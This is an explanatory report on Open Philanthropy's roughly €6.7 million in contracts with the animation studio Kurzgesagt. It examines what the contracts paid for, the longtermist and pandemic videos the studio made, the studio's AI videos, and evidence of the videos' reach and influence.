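# Open Philanthropy's funding of Kurzgesagt for videos on longtermism and existential risk

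## What did Open Philanthropy pay Kurzgesagt for?

Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell is a German animation studio whose YouTube channel explains science, technology and philosophy to a general audience. Between December 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises wealthy donors and directs their giving, recommended three contracts with the studio, worth €6,672,144 in total. They covered videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, translations of existing videos, and short clips for platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. In a December 2022 video, a critic accused the studio of having sold itself to billionaires, and Kurzgesagt published a reply the following month. The payments are the best-documented part of the affair, although some of the published figures conflict and one is wrong.

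### The studio and the funder

Philipp Dettmer founded Kurzgesagt (German for "in a nutshell") in July 2013, soon after graduating from Munich University of Applied Sciences. According to Kurzgesagt's *A little about us*, the studio began as a passion project to make science videos that weren't dry, and its mission is to make "science and humanism appealing to as many people as possible". After ten years, about seventy people worked there. Kurzgesagt describes itself as an English-language company with offices in Munich and Berlin. In June 2026, its English channel had more than 25 million subscribers and over 350 videos. The studio also publishes in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean.

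Kurzgesagt had received foundation money before. The Gates Foundation's grant entry *Kurzgesagt* (2023) records a commitment of $570,000 in November 2015, over 49 months, for digital storytelling that would argue for more and better funding of global health research. The Open Philanthropy contracts were worth about thirteen times as much.

Open Philanthropy mostly directs other people's money. By its own account, its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a conversation with Tuna. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy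 renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work for other donors. In a press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total it had directed since 2014 at more than $4 billion. The three Kurzgesagt contracts, which all predate the name change, amount to less than 0.2% of that total.

The organisation has close ties to effective altruism, a research field and practical movement that "aims to find the best ways to do good", according to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*. Many people in the movement also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, and so the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists therefore have reason to worry most about events that would cut that future short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens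 either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers anything that could severely harm humans on a global scale. The example in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* is a pandemic that collapses the world economy, a disaster from which humanity might well recover.

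### The three contracts

The first contract dates from December 2021. It was worth €2,413,800 over two years, according to *Kurzgesagt*, Open Philanthropy's page on the video creation and translation work, and was for videos "on topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". Kurzgesagt also intended to use the money to translate existing videos into other languages. Open Philanthropy did not name the languages or the videos, or say how the sum was split between new work and translation. The studio's existing videos covered biology, physics and space, so some of the money may have paid for translations of ordinary science videos. Kurzgesagt staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's description of the contract before it was published.

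A larger contract followed in March 2022, providing €2,658,344 for short-form video on platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Open Philanthropy's page on the contract, *Kurzgesagt*, links only "some" of the content to the themes of effective altruism and the long-run future. It gives no subject for the rest, so it does not establish that the whole sum was for longtermist videos.

The third contract, for €1,600,000, returned to the wording of the first and left out the translations. Open Philanthropy said it followed the March 2022 contract. The more exact date of May 2023 comes from a table of Open Philanthropy's grants on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, in its page on another recipient, *Should We Studio*.

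| Date | Value in euros | Value in dollars, as published | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 over two years | $2,855,224 or $2,649,936 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 | about $2,978,000 | Short-form video, some of it on the same topics |
| May 2023 (date from Longterm Wiki) | €1,600,000 | about $1,700,000 | Videos on the same topics |
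| Total | €6,672,144 | about $7.5 million or $7.3 million | |

Only the 2023 contract, about a quarter of the €6.7 million total, has videos about effective altruism and the long-run future as its sole stated purpose. Some of the other €5.1 million also went to these topics, but nobody outside the two organisations can say how much. The total is therefore best read as an upper limit on what Open Philanthropy paid for such videos.

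Those topics are broad. Effective altruists work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as the far future, so a video about a neglected disease could have met the description as easily as one about human extinction. Open Philanthropy listed the first two contracts under global catastrophic risks, which narrows the subject somewhat. It listed the third under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people" who focus on reducing such risks. The funder therefore hoped to recruit people as well as educate them, so that more would care about these dangers and perhaps work on them, but it does not follow that the studio took on a duty to recruit anyone.

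None of the three descriptions mentions artificial intelligence.

The two dollar values for the first contract come from different copies of the same page. Copies from May 2024 and November 2025 give $2,855,224, and a copy from July 2025 gives $2,649,936, each described as the value "at the time of conversion". These figures imply rates of about $1.18 and $1.10 to the euro, so most likely someone converted the same euro amount on two different dates. Open Philanthropy has not explained the difference, and the order of the copies does not show which figure it considers correct. The choice changes the dollar total by about $205,000. The euro amount is safer to use because it is the same in every copy.

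The second contract was worth $2.97 million. Some accounts misreport this as €2.97 million, which overstates the contract's value by roughly €320,000, or 12 per cent.

### Contracts and grants

Open Philanthropy calls each of these payments a contractor agreement, though people commonly call them grants. The distinction bears on what the studio may have owed in return. Under a grant, both parties usually work out the project's scope together, while under a contract one party prescribes work for the other to complete, according to Digital Square's *Grants and Contracts Basics*, a general guide unrelated to this case. A general support grant is even less restrictive, because the recipient can spend it on whatever its work requires. Open Philanthropy gave one of $150,000 to Future of Research, a group that wants to improve how science works.

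The form of the Kurzgesagt agreements gives some reason to expect that they list what the studio must deliver, but the contents of any such list are unknown. It might cover only a number of videos and a schedule, or it might also cover subjects, though Kurzgesagt says that every deal it signs rules out editorial influence.

Under Open Philanthropy's published procedure for ordinary grants, an investigator spends one to three months developing a proposal with the recipient, and senior staff decide whether to support it. If they do, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks and pays. The investigator then checks on the project by phone or form, commonly every six months, and in most cases these informal check-ins replace formal reports. If the recipient wants more money, Open Philanthropy investigates again and looks at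 what the first grant achieved.

It is unclear whether the Kurzgesagt contracts went through the same steps. Open Philanthropy said it "recommended" them too, which suggests that another body may have signed or paid, but it did not name one. It also has not explained why it chose a contract rather than a grant. The studio being a private company does not fully explain the choice, because the Gates Foundation listed its own payment to the studio as a grant.

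Open Philanthropy describes each of the three contracts in a few sentences, without giving the number of videos or any titles. It does not name even "The Last Human", a Kurzgesagt video about humanity's far future. It has published neither the contracts nor any evaluation of what the money achieved. Without a list of deliverables, outsiders cannot work out a price per video or check whether the studio made everything it had agreed to make.

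Open Philanthropy also describes other contracts briefly. All three Kurzgesagt descriptions end with a notice that the organisation usually does not publish pages for contractor agreements but occasionally chooses to. The same notice appears with a much smaller contract, for 3,500,000 yen (about $22,400), that Open Philanthropy recommended with Big Picture, a government affairs consultancy in Japan. The public may therefore know more about the Kurzgesagt payments than it would have if Open Philanthropy had followed its usual practice.

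Open Philanthropy disclosed three contracts with Kurzgesagt, the last of which dates from 2023. No fourth is publicly known, but the funder usually keeps contractor agreements off its website, so it could have recommended another without announcing it. The table on Longterm Wiki includes the three known contracts but displays only ten of the funder's 2,625 entries. Since changing its name to Coefficient Giving, the funder has also replaced its central database with a selection of featured grants for each fund, so a contract's absence from the website is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

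### Other video makers

Kurzgesagt was the largest of several video projects that Open Philanthropy supported in these years. In January 2022, Should We Studio, the project closest in purpose, received a two-year grant of $2,320,000 for animated videos introducing viewers to effective altruism. The grant resulted from a call for applications from outreach projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio*. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $50,000 contract with Gaëtan Selle for videos in French about longtermism, again after a call for applications. Its descriptions of the Kurzgesagt contracts mention no such call, and how the two organisations began working together is not public.

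Open Philanthropy first supported Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, in November 2021, when it recommended two grants totalling $285,000 for videos about AI and its risks, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. In May 2023, the month that Longterm Wiki gives for Kurzgesagt's third contract, it recommended another $1,000,000 for the same purpose. Open Philanthropy named AI as a subject of the videos it funded from Rational Animations, but not of those it funded from Kurzgesagt. This is weak evidence that AI was not a central term of the Kurzgesagt contracts, but not evidence that the studio was to avoid the subject, since "humanity's long-run future" can easily include AI.

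The next grant to Rational Animations, in February 2024, shows that published amounts can change. Open Philanthropy first listed it as €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years. After an update in January 2025, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* lists exactly half the euro amount, €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355), and gives no reason for the change. For Kurzgesagt, only the dollar conversion changed.

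With the revised figure, Rational Animations received about $2.8 million in all and Should We Studio about $2.6 million, which together is less than Kurzgesagt's $7.3 to $7.5 million. This compares only budgets, because the three had audiences of very different sizes and part of Kurzgesagt's money paid for translation and for clips on unspecified subjects.

Support for Should We Studio ended in October 2023 with a further $245,000, which Good Ventures' *Should We Studio* labels an "exit grant". Open Philanthropy had earlier used the term for its $150,000 to Future of Research, meaning a last payment to support a group while it looked for other money. It did not describe Kurzgesagt's 2023 contract as an exit grant, and it has not said whether it meant that contract to be the last.

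## What did the funded videos say about the future and about AI?

Kurzgesagt's video credits are the best evidence of which videos Open Philanthropy paid for. Two videos definitely name Open Philanthropy as a funder, and neither is about AI. "The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future" is about how many people might ever live, and "The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear" is about engineered viruses.

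### Which videos name Open Philanthropy?

Kurzgesagt described Open Philanthropy's part in *The Last Human* (2022) in three different ways. In the YouTube description, Kurzgesagt says the video was "created in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project", an older form of the funder's name. On its web page *The Last Human on Earth*, it calls Open Philanthropy the video's sponsor and gives a shared interest in the far future as the reason. In the video itself, the narrator credits Open Philanthropy only with supporting Kurzgesagt's launch in six more languages: Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. These are probably the translations in the December 2021 contract. The narrator adds that the funder's values "align with ours in many fundamental ways" and that the two will work together on more projects.

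Kurzgesagt's *Let's create together!*, a page for potential partners, says that anyone can become a "credited sponsor" by covering the production costs of a video. The studio separately sells sponsored endcards, which are advertisements at the end of a video. The page features "The Last Human" and lists Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy may have paid the full cost of that video, but the page describes a general offer and doesn't give the terms of this deal.

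The virus video's description, as copied in Video Highlight's *The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear*, reads "made possible through a grant by Open Philanthropy".

A third video, "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?", often appears alongside these two because it covers similar ground, but it credits a different sponsor. The description copied in Lifeboat Foundation's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022) and Vacilando's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* thanks "the author, Will MacAskill" for sponsoring the video.

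| Video | Subject | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Human | Size of humanity's future | Open Philanthropy |
| Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse? | Collapse and recovery | Will MacAskill |
| The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear | Engineered viruses | Open Philanthropy |
| A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention? | Superintelligence | Brilliant, a learning company |
| AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel | Low-quality AI content | No outside sponsor named; promotes the studio's calendar |

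The count of two is a minimum because other long videos may carry the same credit and the table leaves out the short clips that the largest contract paid for.

### "The Last Human"

Kurzgesagt released "The Last Human" on 28 June 2022. According to the transcript in Coconote's *The Future of Humanity*, the narrator begins by observing that people have always thought they lived in the end times. Every generation considers itself important enough to witness the apocalypse, "and then life just goes on". He complains that this habit leads to short-term thinking, but argues that people alive now may really be living at a critical moment, because humanity has invented ways to destroy itself.

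The video then counts how many people have ever lived. Modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago and took 150,000 years to reach a population of two million. Agriculture and then industry sped up population growth, and there are now about eight billion people. About 117 billion humans have been born, of whom 109 billion have died, so roughly 7 per cent of everyone who ever lived is alive today. Our World in Data gives the same total.

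Kurzgesagt assumes a constant 125 million births a year, the level it expects around 2100 based on UN estimates. Its estimate of how many people will be born then depends on how long humanity survives and how far it spreads.

The narrator uses the lifespans of other mammal species to estimate how many people would be born if humans never left Earth. An average mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans 800,000 more. At 125 million births a year, 100 trillion people would still be born, about 850 times as many as have lived so far. If humans lasted ten million years, like the longest-lived mammals, the figure would be 1.2 quadrillion. Earth should stay habitable for about 500 million years.

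If people spread through the solar system, they could live in artificial habitats built from asteroid material and powered by the Sun. The narrator gives no total beyond "orders of magnitude more". He adds that a species spread over many worlds is much harder to wipe out, since only a disaster on the scale of the solar system would reach everyone.

In the last scenario, people live throughout the galaxy. Kurzgesagt multiplies 100 billion stars by 10 billion years and by 100 million births a year around each star, which gives 10²⁹ lives. Dividing all the energy in a galaxy by the energy one person needs gives 10⁴².

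The narrator concludes from these figures that the unborn are by far the largest group of people and "the most disenfranchised". He says that if people now "screw up the present", quadrillions of people may never exist. He asks viewers to see themselves as living at the start of human history. On its web page, the studio calls optimism an "antidote" and says it is crucial that people not lose hope.

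The narrator never uses the words "longtermism" or "effective altruism", but the video's description mentions longtermism next to a link to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Another copy of the description, under Kurzgesagt's name, makes the more direct moral claim that the effect on future generations might be "the most important thing about our actions today".

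### Does the argument work?

The video's multiplication is correct, and its first results do not depend on space travel. For nine tenths of all humans to be born after us, another 1,053 billion births must follow the 117 billion so far. That would take about 7,400 years at the video's current figure of 270 births a minute, or about 142 million a year, and about 8,400 years at the assumed future rate of 125 million a year. One effective altruist, using 140 million births a year, calculated roughly 7,000 years.

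The narrator claims more than this, saying that almost all humans will live in the future if we avoid killing ourselves for "the next few centuries or millennia". Millennia would be enough, but five centuries of births at today's rate would add only 71 billion people, fewer than have already lived. A few centuries are enough only if surviving them makes a very long future likely, for instance because people have settled other worlds by then.

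Steady births are also an assumption, and the narrator admits they are unlikely. If births started at 125 million a year and halved every century, only about 18 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

The larger assumption is that humanity will survive that long. The record of other mammals shows only how long species last against natural dangers, not how long they last once they have nuclear weapons, and Kurzgesagt gives no estimate of that risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand every year, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years and 125 billion more births, roughly as many as in the past, and would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of lasting the 8,400 years worked out above. For the expected number of births to reach 100 trillion, the annual risk would have to be about one in 800,000. A longtermist can accept all this and answer that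 it is the reason to bring the risk down, but then the enormous numbers describe what success would be worth, not what is likely to happen.

The doomsday argument starts from the same 117 billion births and reaches a gloomy conclusion. It treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random person is unlikely to be among the very first, so the total is probably not vastly larger than the number born so far. Assuming 132 million births a year, Scientific American calculates from this a 50 per cent chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. By the same reasoning, there is only a 10 per cent chance that at least nine tenths of all humans are still to come, and about one chance in 850 that the 100 trillion of the Earth-only scenario will be born. Philosophers dispute whether anyone may reason this way, because people know much more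 about their situation than their place in the order of births. The argument still bears on the video because it challenges the inference Kurzgesagt asks viewers to make, that being alive now means being near the beginning of human history.

Kurzgesagt assumes that the unborn matter morally, which none of these numbers shows. The assumption is clearest in the word "disenfranchised", which can reasonably describe a person who will exist and has no vote today, but not someone who never exists, because that person has lost nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On his view, a future with 100 trillion good lives is no better than one with far fewer, as long as nobody who exists is worse off.

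The usual longtermist reply comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poor two centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so under a more careful policy those descendants would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong without being worse for any particular person.

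This is a strong reply to the idea that future people do not count. It is weaker as a defence of the video, because someone can agree that the people who do exist in 200 years should live well and still deny that an empty future is a loss to anybody. Longtermists can add that extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive now, which is reason enough to prevent it without counting the quadrillions who might live later.

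### Collapse and engineered viruses

"Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" came out in August 2022, on the day MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, published *What We Owe the Future*. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, the narrator says Kurzgesagt made the video with MacAskill, and he recommends the book at the end.

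The video's main question is whether humanity could recover from a collapse. The narrator says that civilizations last 340 years on average, but that no collapse has ever set back the whole world. The Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, yet Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and Hiroshima's recovered within a decade of the atomic bomb. Kurzgesagt then imagines a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people. Parfit used the same percentage in 1984 to argue that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, because only the first would end humanity's future. The video is hopeful about recovery because eighty million people would survive, many would know how to farm (about a billion people work in agriculture today), and 2.6 million libraries would preserve much of the knowledge needed to rebuild.

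Coal is the exception. The first industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to reach, and a second might need it too. Kurzgesagt therefore wants people to leave that coal in the ground, both as insurance and to protect the climate. This is the video's most distinctive longtermist argument, since it would hold even if burning coal didn't harm the climate.

The account seems to follow MacAskill's book closely. A Happier World, another video project, summarised the book's chapter on collapse and also put the Black Death's toll at a tenth of humanity. It added the Bronze Age collapse, which the book leaves out. Some viewers criticised Kurzgesagt for leaving it out too.

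Effective altruists also criticized the video. One objected that it seemed to put nuclear war and climate change on the same level as engineered pandemics, did not mention AI until the book recommendation, and made recovery sound too certain. Another watched it with friends new to longtermism, who came away mostly with the message that people should stop burning coal, which they already believed.

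The first complaint is only partly fair. The narrator treats nuclear war and pandemics as comparable threats, but he mentions climate change only in the passage on coal and in the book recommendation. The critic was right about AI, which appears only once, when the narrator lists the book's "counter intuitive" arguments, including that AI and synthetic biology pose risks at least as grave as climate change. "The Last Human" had drawn the same complaint, with one viewer calling AI the elephant in the room. That video covers asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, but not AI. Another viewer guessed that the studio wanted to keep the mood optimistic. This would fit the studio's own emphasis on hope, but Kurzgesagt has not given a reason.

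"The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear" is closer to what these critics wanted, because it deals with one concrete risk and what to do about it. Kurzgesagt says that the price of reading a human genome has fallen from $100 million to $1,000, and that laboratories around the world can copy a new discovery within a year. The same progress that speeds up vaccines also lets more people make dangerous viruses, through malice or carelessness. Kurzgesagt compares this with nuclear technology, where governments restricted knowledge and materials from early on.

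The video proposes that governments and laboratories delay the next pandemic by restricting dangerous genetic data and tracking orders of synthetic DNA, detect new viruses with monitoring stations in large cities, and stop outbreaks with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and faster vaccines. It ends by recommending 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in reducing biological risks. Of the confirmed videos, this one best matches Open Philanthropy's stated aim for the 2023 contract, which was to expand the community working on global catastrophic risks. It is not publicly known which contract paid for the video.

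### The AI videos

Kurzgesagt released a video about the dangers of AI, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, on 6 August 2024. It runs for almost seventeen minutes, and its description names one sponsor, Brilliant, which sells online courses in science and mathematics.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is power. Most animals have narrow intelligence, good for a few tasks, while humans have general intelligence and used it to take over the planet. In the transcript on VoiceTube, the narrator applies the same distinction to the history of AI. Chess programs could do only one thing, and he calls ChatGPT much broader but still narrow. The next step would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to learn any mental task a human can. He says most AI researchers expect AGI this century, and perhaps within a few years.

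AGI would be so powerful because people could copy it. The narrator imagines a million copies working as scientists around the clock and thinking ten times faster than humans. Their speed alone would let them do the work of ten million human scientists, compared with the eight million in the world. Working around the clock instead of forty hours a week would raise that to about forty-two million.

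Some of those copies could do AI research and build better AI, which would be even better at AI research. This feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion, might end in a superintelligence, a system as far above humans as humans are above squirrels. The narrator says this could take months, years or decades and calls it all speculative. The result might be "a god in a box" that brings enormous wealth, or something that ends civilization before anyone can stop it.

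An effective altruist would recognise most of this, but the narrator says nothing about how researchers might make such systems safe, and he neither asks viewers to work on the problem nor refers them to 80,000 Hours. He recommends Brilliant's course on language models, and the video's description advertises a "Survival Kit for the Future" from the studio's shop to anyone "scared of an AI takeover".

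There is therefore little evidence that Open Philanthropy's contracts paid for videos about AI risk. The funder's descriptions of the contracts do not mention AI, neither of the two videos known to credit it is about AI, and the studio's main video on the subject credits Brilliant instead. The contract dates are inconclusive, because the first contract's two years had run out by August 2024 but the 2023 contract has no published end date. Brilliant may also have bought only the advertisement at the end of the video, leaving Kurzgesagt to cover the other costs from its general income. Open Philanthropy's money could have helped indirectly in that case, as it could have for a video on any other subject.

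At the end of the 2024 video, the narrator promised more videos on possible AI futures. *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (7 October 2025) covered a different problem, false information produced by AI tools. Kurzgesagt said its staff had tried AI research tools on a script about brown dwarfs, a kind of failed star. They found more than 80 per cent of the material fairly solid, but the tools had invented or exaggerated some of the rest. Weeks later, the studio found another channel's popular video repeating the same false facts. Future AI tools could then cite that video as a source.

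The danger in this video is to public knowledge and the studio's business, not to human survival. The narrator compares the AI of the time to a complex hammer that does not understand what it is doing. He asks viewers to support human-made work by buying the studio's calendar and names no outside sponsor.

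## How many people did the videos reach, and to what effect?

By March 2025, the two videos that credit Open Philanthropy had about 19.3 million views on Kurzgesagt's English channel, 13.6 million for "The Last Human" and 5.7 million for "The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear". The effect of those views is much harder to determine. The only published count of what viewers did next is that 3,134 people clicked a link in the first six days after "The Last Human" came out.

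### The English channel

Open Philanthropy was paying to reach an existing audience. Kurzgesagt's English channel passed 10 million subscribers in 2019. *We Lied to You... and We'll Do It Again*, a study of viewers' comments by Young, Driessen and Pridmore, gives an undated figure of almost 20 million, which is probably close to the 2022 level. By June 2026 the channel had more than 25 million.

"The Last Human" had 4.2 million views after six days, 12.4 million by May 2024 and 13.6 million by March 2025, so almost a third of the latest total came in the first week. By then it was gaining only about 120,000 views a month. YouTube counts views rather than people, so the number of separate viewers must be smaller.

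These figures are ordinary for Kurzgesagt. The English channel has about four billion views across more than 350 videos, or at most 11.5 million per video. "The Last Human" got slightly more than that, and the virus video got about half. The average is only a rough guide, because it includes short clips and a 2020 video on the coronavirus with over 89 million views. But the virus video also looks weak compared with others released around the same time. It had 5.7 million views after more than a year, while the studio's 2024 video on AI had 8.3 million after seven months and one on cannabis had 10 million after four months.

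Regular viewers would probably have watched whatever Kurzgesagt released that week, so the funding may have had more effect on which topics they saw than on how many of them watched.

### Translations and short clips

Kurzgesagt tells potential partners that it reaches more than 25 million people in nine languages through its channels and social media, but doesn't explain how it counted them. The English channel alone has about that many subscribers, so the studio may have rounded down or allowed for people who follow several accounts.

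A reader commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* in 2025 put the German and Spanish channels at about 2 million subscribers each, compared with 24 million for the English one. The German and Spanish figures are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's money achieved, because both channels existed before Kurzgesagt launched in six more languages in June 2022, and Funk, an online network run by German public broadcasters, had supported the German channel since 2017. The contracts more likely helped the six newer channels, but their subscriber counts would mostly measure interest in ordinary science videos.

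The short clips are even harder to assess, although the contract for them made up 40 per cent of the money. TikTok and YouTube show a view count for each clip, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Kurzgesagt has said which clips the contract paid for, so outsiders can't calculate their total views.

### Cost per view

The total value of the three contracts comes to $0.59 or $0.61 per view of "The Last Human" as of May 2024, depending on which dollar value is used for the first contract. Using later view counts or adding the second credited video's views lowers the figure.

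| Views counted | Number of views | Contract total per view |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Human, May 2024 | 12.4 million | $0.59–0.61 |
| The Last Human, March 2025 | 13.6 million | $0.54–0.55 |
| Both credited videos, March 2025 | 19.3 million | $0.38–0.39 |

These figures are all upper limits on the average cost per view. The true average is probably far lower, because the same money also paid for translations, short clips and perhaps other long videos. If everything the contracts paid for had drawn 100 million views, the average would be about seven cents. A single item, such as a translation that few people watched, could still have cost more than $0.61 a view.

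Outsiders can't work out what the videos cost without knowing what the contracts paid for and how much Kurzgesagt contributed. The studio earns money from advertising and merchandise, which may have covered part of the production.

View counts also don't show whether people watched for a few seconds or twelve minutes. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared YouTube channels about AI safety by minutes watched instead. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, which they assumed was 33 per cent unless a creator supplied better data. They then weighted the minutes for the importance of the audience, how well the message came across and how closely it matched what they wanted viewers to hear. Good channels produced 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that a dollar spent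 promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8 unweighted minutes, and that a dollar spent paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10.

Under the same 33 per cent assumption and without weights, viewers spent about 77 million minutes watching the two credited Kurzgesagt videos. Dividing that by the full value of the contracts gives a little more than 10 minutes per dollar, about the same as paying strangers to watch. This figure is a lower limit for the same reason that the costs per view are upper limits.

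The weighted scores are less reliable. Abramovitch and Chen called the weight for the message perhaps the most subjective, and invited readers to substitute their own. One creator replied that they had undercounted his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by the original cost figure because he had counted unpaid working time for every creator.

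### A channel made to explain AI risk

80,000 Hours, the careers non-profit linked from "The Last Human", started its own video programme in 2025. Its channel, AI in Context, makes long, presenter-led films about the dangers of AI. The team expected its first film, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported that it had 8.9 million by December 2025. The following March, *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the first film had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

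The first film cost about $160,000 including staff time, or roughly two cents a view. People watched it for 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes), slightly more than the estimate for both credited Kurzgesagt videos together. So a new channel could get as much attention as one of the largest science channels on YouTube, at least once. The film had help from 80,000 Hours, which promoted it in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, and from the popularity of "AI 2027", the scenario it was based on, with which other creators had also done unusually well.

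The costs are not directly comparable because the two-cent figure is for a single successful video, whereas the Kurzgesagt total includes work that nobody has listed. The second AI in Context film cost about the same as the first but drew less than a third of the viewing time, so each hour of viewing cost $0.39 instead of $0.11.

Messinger was also unsure what an hour of viewing is worth, and thought it could be anywhere from a third to one three-hundredth as valuable as an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. At the bottom of that range, the first film's $0.11 per hour of viewing becomes $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading, which she still considered competitive with the organisation's other work. But she had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed their behaviour. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, objects more broadly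 that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

### Clicks and sign-ups

"The Last Human" is the only funded video with a published measure of viewers' actions, the number of clicks on its link to an 80,000 Hours article about longtermism. Open Philanthropy also funded 80,000 Hours. In the month the video came out, it recommended $3 million for the non-profit's advertising, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing* (2022).

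On 4 July 2022, Bella Forristal, who ran outreach at 80,000 Hours, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that 3,134 people had followed the link. The video had 4.2 million views by then, so about one person clicked for every 1,340 views. Of the people who clicked, 85 subscribed to the newsletter, or about one for every 49,000 views. Forristal gave the sign-up rate as 2.24 per cent, though 85 out of 3,134 is 2.7 per cent. She may have divided by visits instead of people. Both rates are below the 4.2 per cent average for visitors to the site.

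By May 2024, Kurzgesagt's video description no longer included the link, so many of the later views could not have led to a click. Even if the early rates had held until March 2025, the video would have produced only about 10,000 clicks and 275 subscribers.

The count misses anyone who searched for longtermism a week later, told a friend about it or changed their mind without clicking. Some people also watched more than once, so the share of viewers who clicked was higher than the share of views that led to a click. But some of the 3,134 who clicked may already have been effective altruists, who were discussing the video on their forum within hours of its release.

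Paid advertising brought in far more subscribers. Forristal (2023) reported in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* that 80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on marketing in 2022 and gained 167,000 newsletter subscribers. That is about $16 per subscriber, or more if some would have signed up anyway. At $16 each, the 85 subscribers from "The Last Human" would have cost about $1,350. A single sponsorship brought in around 18,000, more than 200 times as many as the video. Such sponsorships are meant to win sign-ups, while Kurzgesagt's video had other aims, so the gap is weak evidence about which did more to change people's views.

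Forristal did not say which creator ran the successful sponsorship. It could have been Kurzgesagt, which 80,000 Hours' *Which YouTube channels do you watch* lists among the creators the organization worked with. Someone who found 80,000 Hours through Kurzgesagt may therefore have come from 80,000 Hours' own marketing rather than from a video that credits Open Philanthropy.

### Signs of lasting influence

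A count taken after six days is also too early to capture career changes. Forristal said these take about two years on average after someone first hears of 80,000 Hours. The organisation had followed up a small set of social media advertisements from 2017 and, 18 months later, found 70 people who said its advice had changed their career plans. There is no similar published follow-up for "The Last Human".

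Surveys of effective altruists give only indirect evidence. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* asked more than 3,500 people where they had first heard of the movement. The most common answer was personal contacts, at 22.6 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 13.5 per cent and books, articles or blog posts at 13.1 per cent. The survey did not report a figure for Kurzgesagt. Two years later, 2 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women in the movement named a video other than a TED talk as their first contact. Videos therefore brought in a small share of recruits, and Kurzgesagt can account for only part of that share.

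The question could also understate the studio's influence. Respondents chose one source, so someone who watched "The Last Human" and later found 80,000 Hours while searching for an ethical career might well have named the website. People who took the video's argument seriously but never joined the movement would not have answered.

80,000 Hours asked its own users similar questions in 2022. Some had first heard of effective altruism from sponsored mentions by creators such as Ali Abdaal and Tom Scott. The examples did not include Kurzgesagt, but the author had only skimmed those answers. A software fault also left very few responses to the question about how people had found 80,000 Hours.

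Teenagers may be closer to Kurzgesagt's audience. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) covers 63 people aged 15 to 18 in Britain who had won places on programmes run by Leaf, an educational project, and had already heard of effective altruism. Three gave YouTube or a TED talk as their main introduction to it, and eight mentioned one at all. With so few people, the true share giving it as their main introduction could be from about 1 to 13 per cent. The category also combines Kurzgesagt with every other channel.

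Public awareness of effective altruism did not visibly rise after the video. In a survey of 6,130 Americans shortly before "The Last Human", 19 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, according to a research post carried by the podcast The Nonlinear Library. After strict checks to exclude people who were mistaken, the researchers estimated the true share at 2.6 per cent. In October 2023, about 16 per cent said they had heard of it. The comparison is a poor test of the video's effect because the narrator never uses the term and the viewers live all over the world.

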